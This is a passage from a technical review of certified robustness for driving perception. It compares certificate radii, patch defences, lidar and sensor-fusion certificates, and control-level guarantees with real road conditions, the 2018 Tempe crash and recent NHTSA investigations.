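Changing k colour values by one grey level each gives a norm of √k/255. At R = 0.17, k can be about 1,900, out of 6.3 million values in a full Cityscapes image. That is enough to make a distant pedestrian, 16 pixels wide and 40 high, one grey level lighter, or to brighten a single pixel by 25 levels. Turning a pixel from black to white has a norm of √3, or 1.73. This is ten times the radius, and more than twice the 0.82 that SegCertify reached in its hardest Cityscapes settings.

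The following table gives rough norms for some ordinary changes to a full Cityscapes image. The assumptions are invented but modest.

| Change | Assumption | l2 norm | Multiple of 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 256 levels | Errors spread evenly up to half a level | 2.8 | 17 |
| One raindrop on the lens | 60 pixels across, shifts each value by 0.1 | 9.2 | 54 |
| Camera shake of one pixel | Counts only one pole, 300 pixels high, that differs from its background by 0.3 | 12.7 | 75 |
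| Exposure 5% longer | Typical colour value of 0.4 | 50 | 300 |
| Thin fog | Moves every value a tenth of the way to grey, from a typical distance of 0.25 | 63 | 370 |
| Low sun | Whitens an area of 200 by 200 pixels from a value of 0.5 | 173 | 1,000 |

Even the rounding when a camera stores a picture is larger than these radii. The certificate therefore applies to the stored picture, not to the light that reached the sensor. Blur changes pixels along every edge in the image, so its norm is probably far larger than that of the single pole.

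A higher-resolution camera makes the comparison worse. An eight-megapixel image has about 24 million colour values, and brightening them all by one level gives a norm of 19 instead of 9.8. The smoothing radius depends only on σ and τ, so it stays the same unless engineers use the extra pixels to tolerate stronger noise.

A change outside the certified ball may leave the label unchanged, but evidence for that has to come from tests, such as those with wet lenses.

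### The dispute over small balls

Critics of norm balls object that the changes caused by weather and attackers don't stay within them. Niazi and colleagues argue that the guarantees mostly cover changes that don't occur in real images, because natural images vary a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in most others. A ball allows the same distance in every direction, so the direction in which the network is weakest limits its size, even if no real image lies that way. They accept that the ball suits worst-case attacks. Critics who focus on attackers object that someone who puts up a poster has no reason to keep the total change small.

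If an invisible change can turn "person" into "road", the network has a fault whatever the weather, so robustness inside the ball is a necessary minimum. This is one defence of certificates, but a missing certificate doesn't show that the network fails the minimum, and meeting the minimum is little evidence of robustness to larger changes.

Another defence of the ball is that it avoids disputes about the correct label. A change of norm 0.17 can't remove a pedestrian from a picture, so everybody agrees that the label should stay the same. That agreement is harder to get for larger sets of changes.

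The best defence of studying the ball is that certificates for more realistic changes use it as a component. Two of the methods below, for moving vehicles and for variation between similar images, translate the problem into one about a ball and then apply the smoothing theorem. But a radius of 0.17 is still not useful to a planner, and for driving, the critics are right about the existing street-scene certificates.

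### Certificates against patches

A patch certificate limits where a change can occur but not how strong it is. Its perturbation set contains every image made by replacing one rectangle, up to a stated size, with any pattern. Patches can change labels across a large part of an image, as the attacks in "The argument for certified labels in vehicles" showed. Yatsura and colleagues built the first segmentation certificates against patches, using a method called Demasked Smoothing.

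The idea is to hide parts of the image so that the patch can influence only some of the results. Their stronger guarantee, certified recovery, works as follows:

1. Divide the image into vertical columns as wide as the largest expected patch.
2. Make five copies. The first shows columns 1, 6, 11 and so on, the second shows columns 2, 7, 12 and so on, and each copy hides the other four fifths of the image.
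3. Fill in the hidden columns with an inpainting network, which guesses the missing content from what is visible.
4. Segment all five copies and give each pixel the label that most of them produce.
5. Certify the pixel if all five copies agree.

A patch no wider than a column touches at most two neighbouring columns, each visible in a different copy, so it can change at most two of the five votes. If all five agreed on the clean image, a majority of at least three still agrees after the attack. The proof is deterministic and holds for any patch pattern, inpainting method or segmentation network. In general, if a patch can affect T copies, the method needs at least 2T + 1 copies.

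Certified detection gives a weaker guarantee but does not change the segmentation. The car uses the labels of the original image, and the software checks them against copies in which a column hides part of the scene. The column moves across the image in overlapping steps, so at least one copy hides the whole patch. If a pixel has the same label in the original and in every copy, the software verifies it. Otherwise, it raises an alert. If a pixel passes this check on the clean image, an attacker cannot change its label without triggering an alert, because the copy that hides the patch still produces the old label.

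Yatsura and colleagues tested both on ADE20K, a collection of indoor and outdoor photographs with 150 classes. These are the results with BEiT-B, a transformer network. Recall is the share of a class's true pixels that the model labels correctly. "Large classes" fill, on average, more than 20% of each image they appear in.

| | Recovery, patch of 0.5% of the image | Detection, patch of 1% |
|---|---|---|
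| Certified and correct pixels | 46.22% | 63.55% |
| Certified recall, large classes | 41.26% | 57.33% |
| Certified recall, all classes | 12.98% | 32.55% |
| mIoU of the segmentation | 24.92% | 53.08% |
| False alerts on correct pixels of clean images | none | 20.04% |

Recovery roughly halves the mIoU because the network has to label each scene from only a fifth of it. Detection keeps the ordinary network's accuracy but raises an alert on one in five correctly labelled pixels when there is no attack. A planner would have to treat these alerts much like abstentions.

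In a test with another network, Yatsura and colleagues painted the hidden columns black instead of inpainting them. The share of certified and correct pixels under detection fell from 63% to 21%, because the network treated the black stripes as objects.

They also adapted an older method for classifiers, which shows the network one narrow stripe of the image at a time, with the rest blacked out. This certified 28% of the pixels correctly, although its mIoU was only 0.42%. The network classified the black areas as wall, a common class in ADE20K, and gave nearly every pixel that label. This is another case where labels are provably stable because they don't depend on the scene.

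### How large a one-percent patch is on a street

The physical size of a permitted patch depends on its distance. The lane example in "What a vehicle can do where the model abstains" assumes that an object one metre wide covers 100 pixels at 20 metres, so it would cover 200 at 10 metres. One percent of a Cityscapes image is about 21,000 pixels. A square patch of that size has sides of 145 pixels, or about 72 centimetres at 10 metres. The sides of the 0.5% patch are about half a metre at the same distance.

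The poster that Nesti and colleagues photographed in a street, 1 metre by 2 metres, would fill 3.8% of the image at 10 metres and 1% at about 20 metres. A certificate for patches of that 1% size and shape therefore stops covering the poster once the car is closer than about 20 metres. A car at 50 km/h needs about 23 metres to stop. Engineers can plan for larger patches. Yatsura and colleagues found that detection still worked well for patches filling 5% of the image, while recovery gradually got worse as the size rose to 2%.

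Pedestrians are harder to certify. At 10 metres, a person half a metre wide is about 100 pixels across, roughly the width of one column in the recovery method for a 0.5% patch. She usually spans two columns and at most three, so at least two of the five copies don't show her at all. All five votes can be "person" only if the inpainting network fills in a pedestrian in the same place. In detection, some position of the moving column also hides her completely. Her pixels will therefore almost always lack a certificate or raise an alert.

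Yatsura and colleagues acknowledge that small objects are fundamentally difficult, because a patch could cover one entirely and then even a person could not label it. They attribute the better results with columns than with rows to the horizon, since a vertical slice shows part of everything from ground to sky. Columns should therefore suit street scenes, but they are also the shape most likely to hide a pole or a pedestrian. This is a prediction, because neither of their datasets consists of driving scenes.

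Patch certificates are useful for driving even without an attacker, because they cover any raindrop, splash of mud or spot of glare that fits inside the permitted rectangle, however much it changes the pixels there. The raindrop in the table above is 54 times too large for the l2 ball but covers only 0.13% of the image. However, the column method needs at least 4N + 1 copies for N patches, so ten drops would require 41, each showing about a fortieth of the scene.

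Speed is less of an obstacle than with SegCertify. Five data-centre graphics cards took 1.2 hours to certify the 2,000 ADE20K validation images for recovery and 2 hours for detection, or 2.2 and 3.6 seconds per image. A car at 50 km/h travels 30 to 50 metres in that time.

The car may receive an image that already contains a patch. With recovery, the opening section's argument about distance still holds, because removing a patch is the same kind of change as adding one. If the software certifies a label on the received image, it would have given the clean image the same label. Detection doesn't guarantee this, because its certificate depends on whether the pixel would also have passed the check on the clean image, which the car never receives.

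Yatsura and colleagues certified clean images against two patches at once to estimate how many labels would remain provable on attacked images. With patches of only 0.1% of the image, 42% of ADE20K pixels were certified and correct. The researchers point out that the same reasoning applies to norm balls, where it means doubling the radius.

The engineer must also assume a patch size before the attacker chooses one. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) proposes estimating the size and then applying an existing certificate, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimate is.

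Most patch certificates are for classifiers. PatchCleanser, which came before Demasked Smoothing, masks the image in two rounds and uses the second to resolve disagreements. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), it reaches 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image, with 83.9% accuracy on clean images. A classifier needs only one label per image and can often find it from the visible part, but segmentation also has to label the hidden pixels. *MRCert* (2026) aims to certify images that already contain a patch, as a car would need, but it is also for classifiers.

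### Brightness, rotation and other changes with few parameters

Some changes affect every pixel but take only one or two numbers to describe. Brightening adds the same amount b to every colour value, and a tilted camera rotates the image by one angle. For such changes, a certificate can cover a range of b or of angles instead of a ball of pixel values.

The smoothing proof works for brightness with almost no change. The software draws random values of b, brightens or darkens the whole image by each, and takes a vote. Two successive brightness changes add up, so an attacker's change moves the centre of the random values just as δ does in the original proof. If b has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a label has a true share of 0.99, the label is safe for any change of up to 0.1 × Φ⁻¹(0.99), or about 0.23, which is 59 grey levels on every pixel. A change of that size has an l2 norm of about 580,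 thousands of times a typical certified radius.

The proof can cover large changes in brightness because it covers almost nothing else. It describes the change with a single number for the whole image, so it doesn't cover a shadow that darkens only half the street, or faint noise added to the brightened image. Very bright or dark pixels cause a further difficulty, because a value that has reached 1 cannot rise any further, so two brightness changes no longer add up exactly.

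Rotation needs an extra step because each rotation has to interpolate between neighbouring pixels. Rotating an image by 10 degrees and then by 5 therefore gives a slightly different result from rotating it by 15. A sound certificate must bound this interpolation error and treat it as an additional small perturbation within an l2 ball. In segmentation, the labels also rotate with the scene, so the correct label at a given pixel may change.

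Niazi and colleagues note that guarantees of this type are easy to interpret but apply only to transformations chosen in advance. An engineer can write a formula for exposure much more easily than for wet asphalt at dusk. Real conditions also occur together, and separate certificates for brightness and rotation don't cover an image that is both darker and rotated.

### Learning the changes from similar images

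Niazi and colleagues' randomized manifold smoothing is meant to work without an explicit description of the changes. As described in "Certifying labels by adding random noise", it adds noise only along the directions in which the 500 most similar images differ, so the certified region is an ellipsoid.

The gains on portraits grow with the noise up to a point. At σ = 0.1, certified pixel accuracy was 94%, compared with 90% for uniform noise. At σ = 1.0, it was 68%, compared with 27%. Certified mIoU at σ = 0.5 was 57%, compared with 5%. But equal values of σ don't mean equally large changes, as Niazi and colleagues acknowledge, because their method scales the noise by the variation between images. Their comparisons with matched norms suggest that much of the benefit comes from leaving out most directions.

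The guarantee is mathematically valid for the ellipsoid, but it is a separate assumption that the ellipsoid describes natural variation. Niazi and colleagues assume that images lie close to a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels, and that the 500 neighbours are dense enough to show its shape near the image in question. They also assume that the ordinary distance between two images is meaningful locally. They consider this more natural for aligned portraits, where the eyes are always in about the same place, than for ordinary photographs. They mention objects that move across the pixel grid as an unsolved problem, and nearly everything in street images moves this way.

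The choice of images also limits the guarantee. If a dataset has no foggy pictures, the neighbours do not differ by fog, so the certificate does not cover fog, and nothing in the certificate shows the omission.

Unlike a small l2 ball, a learned set can also include changes that alter the correct answer. In one test, a network judged whether a person was smiling, and 92% of its answers were correct and certified at σ = 0.5. Yet Niazi and colleagues report that their noise alters smiles and opens or closes mouths. If a change turns a smile into a neutral expression, a proof that the network still answers "smiling" guarantees a wrong answer. The same could happen on a street with two similar images of a crossing, one with a pedestrian and one without. Noise along the difference between them would make the pedestrian appear and disappear, and a pixel in that area could be certified because the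 network labeled it "road" throughout.

### Lidar points

Lidar perception needs its own certificates because its input is a list of points in space instead of a grid of colours. Fischer and colleagues extended SegCertify to point clouds, but they tested this extension on ShapeNet, a collection of computer models of single objects, and not on street scans.

An l2 radius is small here as well. If each point in a 30,000-point scan is off by 2 centimetres, the total change has an l2 norm of about 3.5 metres, whereas noise with a standard deviation of 25 centimetres and a threshold of 0.75 gives a certified radius of 17 centimetres.

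Besides shifting points, fog and snow remove some from the scan and add others where there is nothing solid. A ball around a fixed list of coordinates contains only shifted versions of the same points, so it excludes these scans whatever its radius.

Tests give an idea of how much these changes matter. In *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment*, Abou Haidar, Chariot and colleagues (2026) trained several networks on clean scans and ran them on artificially degraded ones. The table shows the mIoU of two of these networks on a version of nuScenes, a driving dataset. Crosstalk is interference from other lidar units.

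| Condition | HARP-NeXt | MinkowskiNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean scans | 77.1% | 73.5% |
| Fog | 72.2% | 53.6% |
| Snow | 65.6% | 40.4% |
| Missing beams | 67.8% | 68.5% |
| Motion blur | 34.9% | 73.4% |
| Crosstalk | 67.3% | 26.6% |
| Scans resembling a different sensor | 39.6% | 51.0% |

Motion blur hardly affects MinkowskiNet but cuts HARP-NeXt's score by more than half, while the pattern is reversed for crosstalk. An engineer choosing a perturbation set therefore has to know how the network fails as well as what the weather is like. For fog and snow, these figures are more informative than a certificate for shifts of a few centimetres, although none of them is a guarantee.

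Networks can lose as much accuracy in a new city as they do with a degraded sensor. When Abou Haidar and colleagues ran the nuScenes networks on scans from Paris, recorded with the same model of lidar and partly in rain, the best mIoU was 32.5%. Nobody can describe the difference between the two sets of scans as a change to a particular scan, so this kind of certificate cannot cover it.

### Certifying a moving car in camera and lidar data

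*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies detectors that combine a camera with lidar. The changes it covers are much closer to those seen in traffic than the changes in a norm ball are. In one case, the car ahead turns by up to 30 degrees in either direction, and in the other, it is between 10 and 15 metres away. The detectors draw a three-dimensional box around the car and do not label pixels.

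The method covers a continuous range of positions with a fine grid. For turning, it divides the 60 degrees into 600 steps of 0.1 degrees and runs the detector on 1,000 noisy copies of the data at each step. It uses the median result of the copies as its output. Between two grid positions, the camera image differs from the nearest one by at most M₁ and the lidar points by at most M₂. With noise levels σ₁ and σ₂, the median at any position in between is at least as high as the result at the nearest grid position with the rank

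Φ(−√(M₁²/σ₁² + M₂²/σ₂²)).

If the two ratios are 0.6 and 0.8, the square root is 1 and the rank is about 0.16, so the guaranteed confidence is the lowest 16th percentile on the grid. A finer grid reduces M₁ and M₂ and moves the rank towards the median. Each step is an ordinary l2 certificate, and the grid combines them into one certificate for the whole movement.

Huang and colleagues tested four detectors in 62 simulated scenes for each movement. All four detectors found the car in every undisturbed scene. The table gives the share of scenes in which the detector provably reports the car with a confidence of at least 0.8, and the share in which its box provably has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box.

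| Detector | Sensors | Turning: detected | Turning: box | Distance: detected | Distance: box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.81% | 0% | 27.42% | 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.00% | 53.23% | 61.29% | 48.39% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Combining sensors helps CLOCs place the box, but it is not a general remedy. FocalsConv always detects the turning car, but its box is never guaranteed to be in the right place. This reflects real errors and not only a cautious certificate, because the researchers also found angles at which the boxes were wrong in every scene. SECOND's box could be guaranteed for every scene up to 20 degrees, but never with enough confidence to report a car.

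Unlike most guarantees in this field, these compare the output with the ground truth. The car's true position is known because the engineer generates the scenes in a simulator. A certified box is therefore correct as well as stable for every position in the range, which is closer to what a planner needs.

The method also cannot certify the scene in front of a moving vehicle, because it needs the images and scans that the sensors would record at each grid position, and a car on the road has only those from its actual position. Huang and colleagues therefore describe certification as work to do before deployment. Their result also assumes that within a small enough step the data differ most at the step's ends, which they checked by experiment but did not prove. The statistical confidence is 95%, lower than SegCertify's 99.9%.

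The camera images were only 64 by 87 pixels, while a full Cityscapes image has almost 400 times as many. Size matters because the difference between the images at neighbouring grid positions must not be much larger than the noise. In the pole example, a shift of one pixel had a norm of 12.7, about 50 times a noise level of 0.25. A grid for full-sized images might therefore need steps of a few hundredths of a pixel, and each position would need its own 1,000 runs.

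### Road conditions and the sets that cover them

In the table, "covered" means that a proof exists for street segmentation and includes the change as it would occur. "Partly" means that the proof exists for a simplified form of the change, for other data or for another task.

| Condition | Closest perturbation set | Coverage | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the stored image with a norm below R | l2 ball | Covered | Most published attacks are larger |
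| Sensor noise of one grey level everywhere | l2 ball | Not covered | Norm of 9.8, far above published radii |
| Poster beside the road | One patch of limited size | Partly | Tested on general photographs, and pedestrians rarely receive certificates |
| Raindrop, mud or a spot of glare on the lens | One or more patches | Partly | Many drops need many copies, each showing little of the scene |
| Change of exposure | Range of brightness values | Partly | Shadows and saturated pixels break the formula |
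| Tilt or vibration of the camera | Range of angles or shifts | Partly | Interpolation errors, and the true labels move too |
| The car ahead turns or changes its distance | Grid of simulated positions | Partly | Boxes instead of pixels, small images, simulator only |
| Fog, snow or darkness in camera images | Variation between similar images | Not covered | Tested on portraits, and the dataset must contain the condition |
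| Fog, snow or lost beams in lidar scans | Small shifts of points | Not covered | Points disappear and new ones appear |
| Unfamiliar city or unknown object | None of these sets | Not covered | It is a new scene, not an altered version of a known one |

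## From certified pixels to a safe manoeuvre

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road and the segmentation network labels her pixels "person", with a valid certificate. For those labels to lead to a safe manoeuvre, six things have to be true:

1. The labels are stable, so no change to the image within R would replace them with another class.
2. The labels are correct.
3. The software finds the pedestrian, meaning that it groups enough of her pixels into one object and places that object on the road.
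4. The software keeps track of her from one image to the next.
5. The planner chooses a response that avoids her.
6. The car carries out that response in the space it has left.

The certificate proves only the first step. A failure at a later step does not always cause a crash, since lidar may find a person whom the camera model missed, and a planner may brake just as hard for a "rider". But each step needs its own evidence. The second step already fails for many certified pixels in bad weather, so the step after that is best tested on labels that are both certified and correct.

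### A pedestrian at 50 metres

An object's width in pixels is roughly its real width times the camera's focal length (in pixels), divided by its distance. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, close to that of the Cityscapes cameras, a person half a metre wide and 1.7 metres tall fits into a rectangle of 20 by 68 pixels at 50 metres, which is 1,360 pixels, or 0.065% of the image. The person's body fills perhaps two thirds of the rectangle, or about 900 pixels.

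SegCertify reached a certified pixel accuracy of 88% on Cityscapes, which leaves about 250,000 pixels per image that the model either gets wrong or abstains on. That is enough to miss 280 pedestrians of about 900 pixels each. An accuracy of 99.9% would still leave enough pixels to miss two.

The car may already need to brake at 50 metres. Vassilev and colleagues calculate the stopping distance in metres as

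s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f),

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road. At 48 km/h with a reaction time of one second, a car needs about 26 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). On the wet road, the software has to find the pedestrian while she covers less than a thousandth of the image.

Engineers can turn pixel certificates into a guarantee about an object if they set a fixed rule for detecting it. Suppose the software registers a person wherever at least 300 pixels in a small area have the label "person". In a Lipschitz network, the squared budgets needed to flip individual pixels add up. If each of the pedestrian's 900 pixels has a radius of 0.01, an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can flip at most 100 of them, and the software still detects her. If each has a radius of 0.004, the attacker may be able to flip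 625, so only 275 are certain to remain and the guarantee fails. The rule should count pixels in an area without requiring them to form a connected shape, because flipping one row of 20 pixels across her waist would split the shape in two.

With SegCertify, all the certified labels in an image hold at once, so no attack within R can turn any of 300 certified "person" pixels into road, but an attack can turn them into abstentions. The rule therefore also has to count abstained pixels as possibly belonging to a person, which brings back the needless stops described in "What a vehicle can do where the model abstains".

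The certified segmentation studies report results for pixels and classes, not for individual pedestrians, so their scores do not show how many pedestrians at 50 metres would pass such a rule.

### Scoring errors by their effect on the plan

Counting objects instead of pixels still gives a pedestrian behind the car the same weight as one in front of it. Several research groups have therefore scored perception by its effect on the planner.

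*Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) scores a detector by how much a plan changes when the planner is given the detected objects instead of the true ones. A missed car counts little against the detector if it hardly changes the plan. People with no special training agreed with this score significantly more often than with the usual detection scores.

A second approach weights each road user by how sensitive the plan is to that road user. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) applied stricter detection thresholds to the road users that mattered most to the plan. This worsened the score of Megvii, the detector it tested, so some of Megvii's errors involved these road users and were likely to affect driving.

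An error can matter even when it doesn't change the car's behaviour. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) gives the example of a car passing between two close obstacles. Suppose the planner gives "continue" a cost of 10 and "brake" a cost of 12, and a position error raises the cost of continuing to 11.9. The car still continues, so a score based on behaviour records no error, although a slightly larger error would have made the car brake. The paper's metric instead measures how the error changes the expected utility of the planner's options.

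These metrics would change how researchers rank certified models. Abstentions along a roofline would barely affect a model's score, while a few hundred lost pixels on a pedestrian in the lane could outweigh everything else in the image. Because the metrics score objects, researchers would first need a rule for turning certified pixels into objects.

Training has a similar problem. Abrecht and colleagues point out that standard loss functions weight every example equally, while in safety engineering some errors are much more severe than others. Developers can weight errors by severity or train the network on more of the dangerous cases.

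The planner's quality limits how reliable a planner-centred score can be. If the planner does not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, failing to detect such a person may barely change the plan, and the error will be scored as minor.

Vassilev and colleagues use a criterion that depends less on a particular planner. In their simulations, a car approaches a stop sign at 48 km/h while five detectors look for it. The detectors' average confidence must reach 0.75 before the car is within its stopping distance and must not fall below that level afterwards. They add the second condition because a sudden drop could make the software stop braking. A certified version could require at least 300 certified "person" pixels from the stopping distance until the car has stopped.

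### Thirty-six images an hour

With α = 0.001, SegCertify guarantees that each image has at most a 0.1% chance of containing a false certificate. A camera that supplies 10 images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so up to 36 images an hour, on average, could contain a false certificate. This holds even if the images aren't independent, because expected values still add.

The figure is an upper limit on how often the software issues a false certificate, which happens when the sample suggests that a pixel's vote share exceeds the threshold τ but the true share does not. The error may be slight. At σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, the software reports a radius of 0.169. A pixel with a true share of 0.74 has a radius of at least 0.161, so the error matters only if an attacker makes a change larger than 0.161 but within the reported radius. A falsely certified pixel may also show the sky, and its label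 may be correct.

The figure of 36 is also not an upper limit on dangerous images, because it leaves out valid certificates for wrong labels. If 4% of pixels are certified but wrong, as in one set of SegCertify results on Cityscapes, that is about 84,000 pixels per image. Many of these errors do not affect driving either, but the choice of α does not limit how many there are.

Reducing the 36 would take fairly little extra computation. Allowing only one such image in 10,000 hours would require an α of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁹. With the Bonferroni correction and τ = 0.75, a pixel with unanimous votes would then need 120 noisy copies to pass instead of 75. SegCertify is far too slow to process 10 images a second with either number of copies, but sampling error is clearly not the main obstacle to safe driving.

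Tracking an object across images is harder. A certificate for one image does not cover the next, and SegCertify draws new noise on each run. A pixel with a true vote share of 0.99 passes in about 92% of runs, so it passes ten times in a row only about 43% of the time, even if the car and the scene are still. An object rule that needs 300 of 900 pixels to pass is less affected by these random failures, provided the pixels do not all fail together.

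If the software had an independent 1% chance of losing a pedestrian in each image, it would have about a 39% chance of losing her at least once in 50 images, or five seconds. A good tracker can bridge a gap of one image, but some trackers start again from nothing, as one did before a fatal crash in 2018.

### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used recorded data to reconstruct what the software did. The car was travelling at about 71 km/h when it first detected her.

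| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Not moving | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving | None |
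| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and starts a gradual slowdown |

The third step in the chain succeeded early. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was still 74 metres away, and by the formula above it needed about 48 metres to stop on the dry road. It had detected something in time to stop, but it did not work out that she was walking into its lane.

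The changing classifications were one reason, because the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever the class changed. Without those positions, the software often treated her as stationary. If it then classified her as a vehicle or bicycle and the class stayed the same for a moment, it predicted that she would continue along the lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

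The planner added to the problems. Uber had included the one-second suppression of braking because it was worried about false alarms. After that second, the design allowed full braking only if it could prevent the collision, not to reduce the severity of the impact. The company relied on the human operator to take over, but she had been looking down for most of the final six seconds while her phone streamed a television show.

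Pixel certificates would probably not have prevented this crash. The classifications in the table came from radar and lidar, not from camera labels. Even so, each classification could have been stable for its own scan and still have changed with the next scan. After the crash, Uber addressed the problem more directly by keeping an object's earlier positions when its class changes. It also changed the software to allow maximum braking when a collision is unavoidable.

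A coarser class might have helped with the tracking. Vehicle and bicycle both belong to "dynamic obstacle" in the hierarchy that Anani and colleagues used for AdaptiveCertify. A tracker that used this broader class would not have needed to restart when the label switched between the two, although switches to and from "other" would still have caused problems.

### Official cases from 2025 and 2026

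The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has recently opened several investigations into cars that failed to react properly to what was in front of them. Opening an investigation does not establish fault, and the published summaries rarely distinguish perception failures from planning failures.

Unstable labels are most plausible as a cause where cars hit things that were standing still. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) describes an investigation into driver-assistance software after five crashes into stopped vehicles, which also injured 11 people. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, the agency identified 16 crashes of Avride's test cars in Texas. Some cars hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane, and others did not slow for stopped vehicles. Certification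 could have exposed the weakness if tiny changes in the image had switched the labels on these obstacles, but neither account suggests that they did. Avride's later recall of 223 vehicles concerned lane changes and merging, which suggests a planning problem or a failure to predict what other drivers would do.

A certificate looks even less relevant to several Waymo cases. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company's November recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. The recalls concerned closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control. Some vehicles had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A correct, certified "person" label on a police officer would not show what the officer's hand signal means. Similarly, "road" is the correct label for the surface of a closed lane, but it does not show that the lane is closed.

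Waymo's cars had also driven past stopped school buses with flashing lights and extended stop arms. The company issued a software recall in December 2025, and its recall filing reported no collisions. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the agency began to examine in November 2026 whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said the new software was fully in place. Even with every pixel of the bus labelled correctly, the car would still have to recognise the signal and obey it.

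Stopping can itself be dangerous. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports, so it is not publicly known whether perception played any part.

### Carrying a guarantee into the controls

*Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) connects a guarantee about perception to the car's behaviour by combining randomized smoothing with a lane-keeping controller. A network classifies the weather or the road surface from a camera image. The software converts the class into a range of possible tyre grip, and the controller chooses a speed and steering that remain stable for every value in that range.

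They also relax what the certificate has to prove. If it is raining and the network reports snow, the car merely drives more slowly than necessary. Each class therefore has a set of safe replacements. Heavy rain may become snow, but not light rain or sunshine. If a is the winning class and b is the most common class outside its safe set, the prediction stays within the set for changes up to

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b)).

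Suppose that in the noisy copies of an image, heavy rain gets 55% of the votes, snow 40% and light rain 5%. With σ = 0.25, a certificate against any change of class has a radius of only 0.05, because snow's share is close to heavy rain's. If mistaking heavy rain for snow counts as safe, the rival class is light rain and the radius rises to 0.22. Certifying only against dangerous changes would also suit segmentation, since labelling a pedestrian as a rider is much less dangerous than labelling one as road.

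However, the safe sets have to be reversed on the road. Yang and colleagues state their result for a clean image, but the car may have received an altered one. If the received image gets the label "sunny", the formula places no limit on the radius, because every other class is in sunny's safe set. Yet the clean image may have shown snow. At run time, a label's safe set must therefore contain the true conditions for which that label is a safe answer. For "sunny", the only such condition is sunshine, so it needs the strictest certificate, while "snow" needs none.

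Yang and colleagues tested two versions, one that picks a class and one that estimates grip directly as a number. They attacked the images to make the car drive too fast, then measured how unstable its steering became. A score of zero means the car holds its lane. For the smoothed classifier, the table shows results for the best of three noise levels.

| Images | Classifier | Smoothed classifier | Grip estimate | Smoothed grip estimate |
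|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA simulator | 200 | 6.4 | 200 | 0 |
| RTK, real road surfaces | 37.5 | 19.0 | 200 | 0 |
| RobotCar, real weather | 61.5 | 6.8 | 200 | 0 |

The smoothed grip estimate did this at almost the same speed as without an attack. The smoothed classifier was much better than the ordinary one, but not perfectly stable, so the guarantee cannot have covered every attacked image. The guarantee also assumes that the true grip lies within the range given to the controller. Without an attack, the ordinary classifier was wrong on 1.4% to 5.8% of images, depending on the dataset, and the proof does not remove such errors.

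A newer method uses formal verification instead of smoothing. *GUARDIAN*, by Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, is a safety filter that checks each command before the vehicle carries it out:

1. A network estimates the vehicle's position from a camera image.
2. A verifier calculates every estimate that the network could have produced if an attacker had changed each pixel value by at most ε.
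3. The filter widens this range by the network's largest known error on clean images.
4. It checks whether the planned command is safe for every position in the widened range. If not, it chooses the command with the best worst-case outcome.

For the fourth step, the software calculates in advance the positions from which the vehicle can stay within the safe area, whatever disturbances occur. Suppose an aircraft on a runway appears to be 6 metres from the centre line. If attacks and estimation errors together mean it could be anywhere from 4 to 8 metres away, the filter has to protect it throughout that range.

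Rober and colleagues tested this filter on a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. An attack drove the unprotected aircraft off the runway, but the filter kept it on the runway, taking about 0.03 seconds per step. All 100,000 simulated paths they drew to check the theorem also stayed on the runway. But each camera image had only 8 by 16 pixels, and the advance calculation grows exponentially with the number of values that describe the vehicle's state. The method also needs known limits on the attack and on the network's ordinary errors. The guarantee applies to the vehicle's true position only if the limit on ordinary errors holds in every condition the vehicle encounters.

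*VISION-SLS* (2026) plans a path and designs the controller together, using a bound on the perception error. Its guarantee also holds only if that bound is valid. In a test based on a one-tenth-scale racing car with 64 lidar readings, it achieved 100% safety, compared with 93% for an earlier method.

Other methods guarantee safety with a chosen probability over a period of time. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (Lee, Han and Chung, 2026) uses conformal prediction to limit how hard a car may accelerate behind another, with the lead car's earlier accelerations as calibration data. The car met the required level of safety in 99.97% of 10,000 simulated trials, compared with the guaranteed minimum of 85%. On average, the method allowed the car to accelerate 5.9 m/s² harder than a worst-case rule would.

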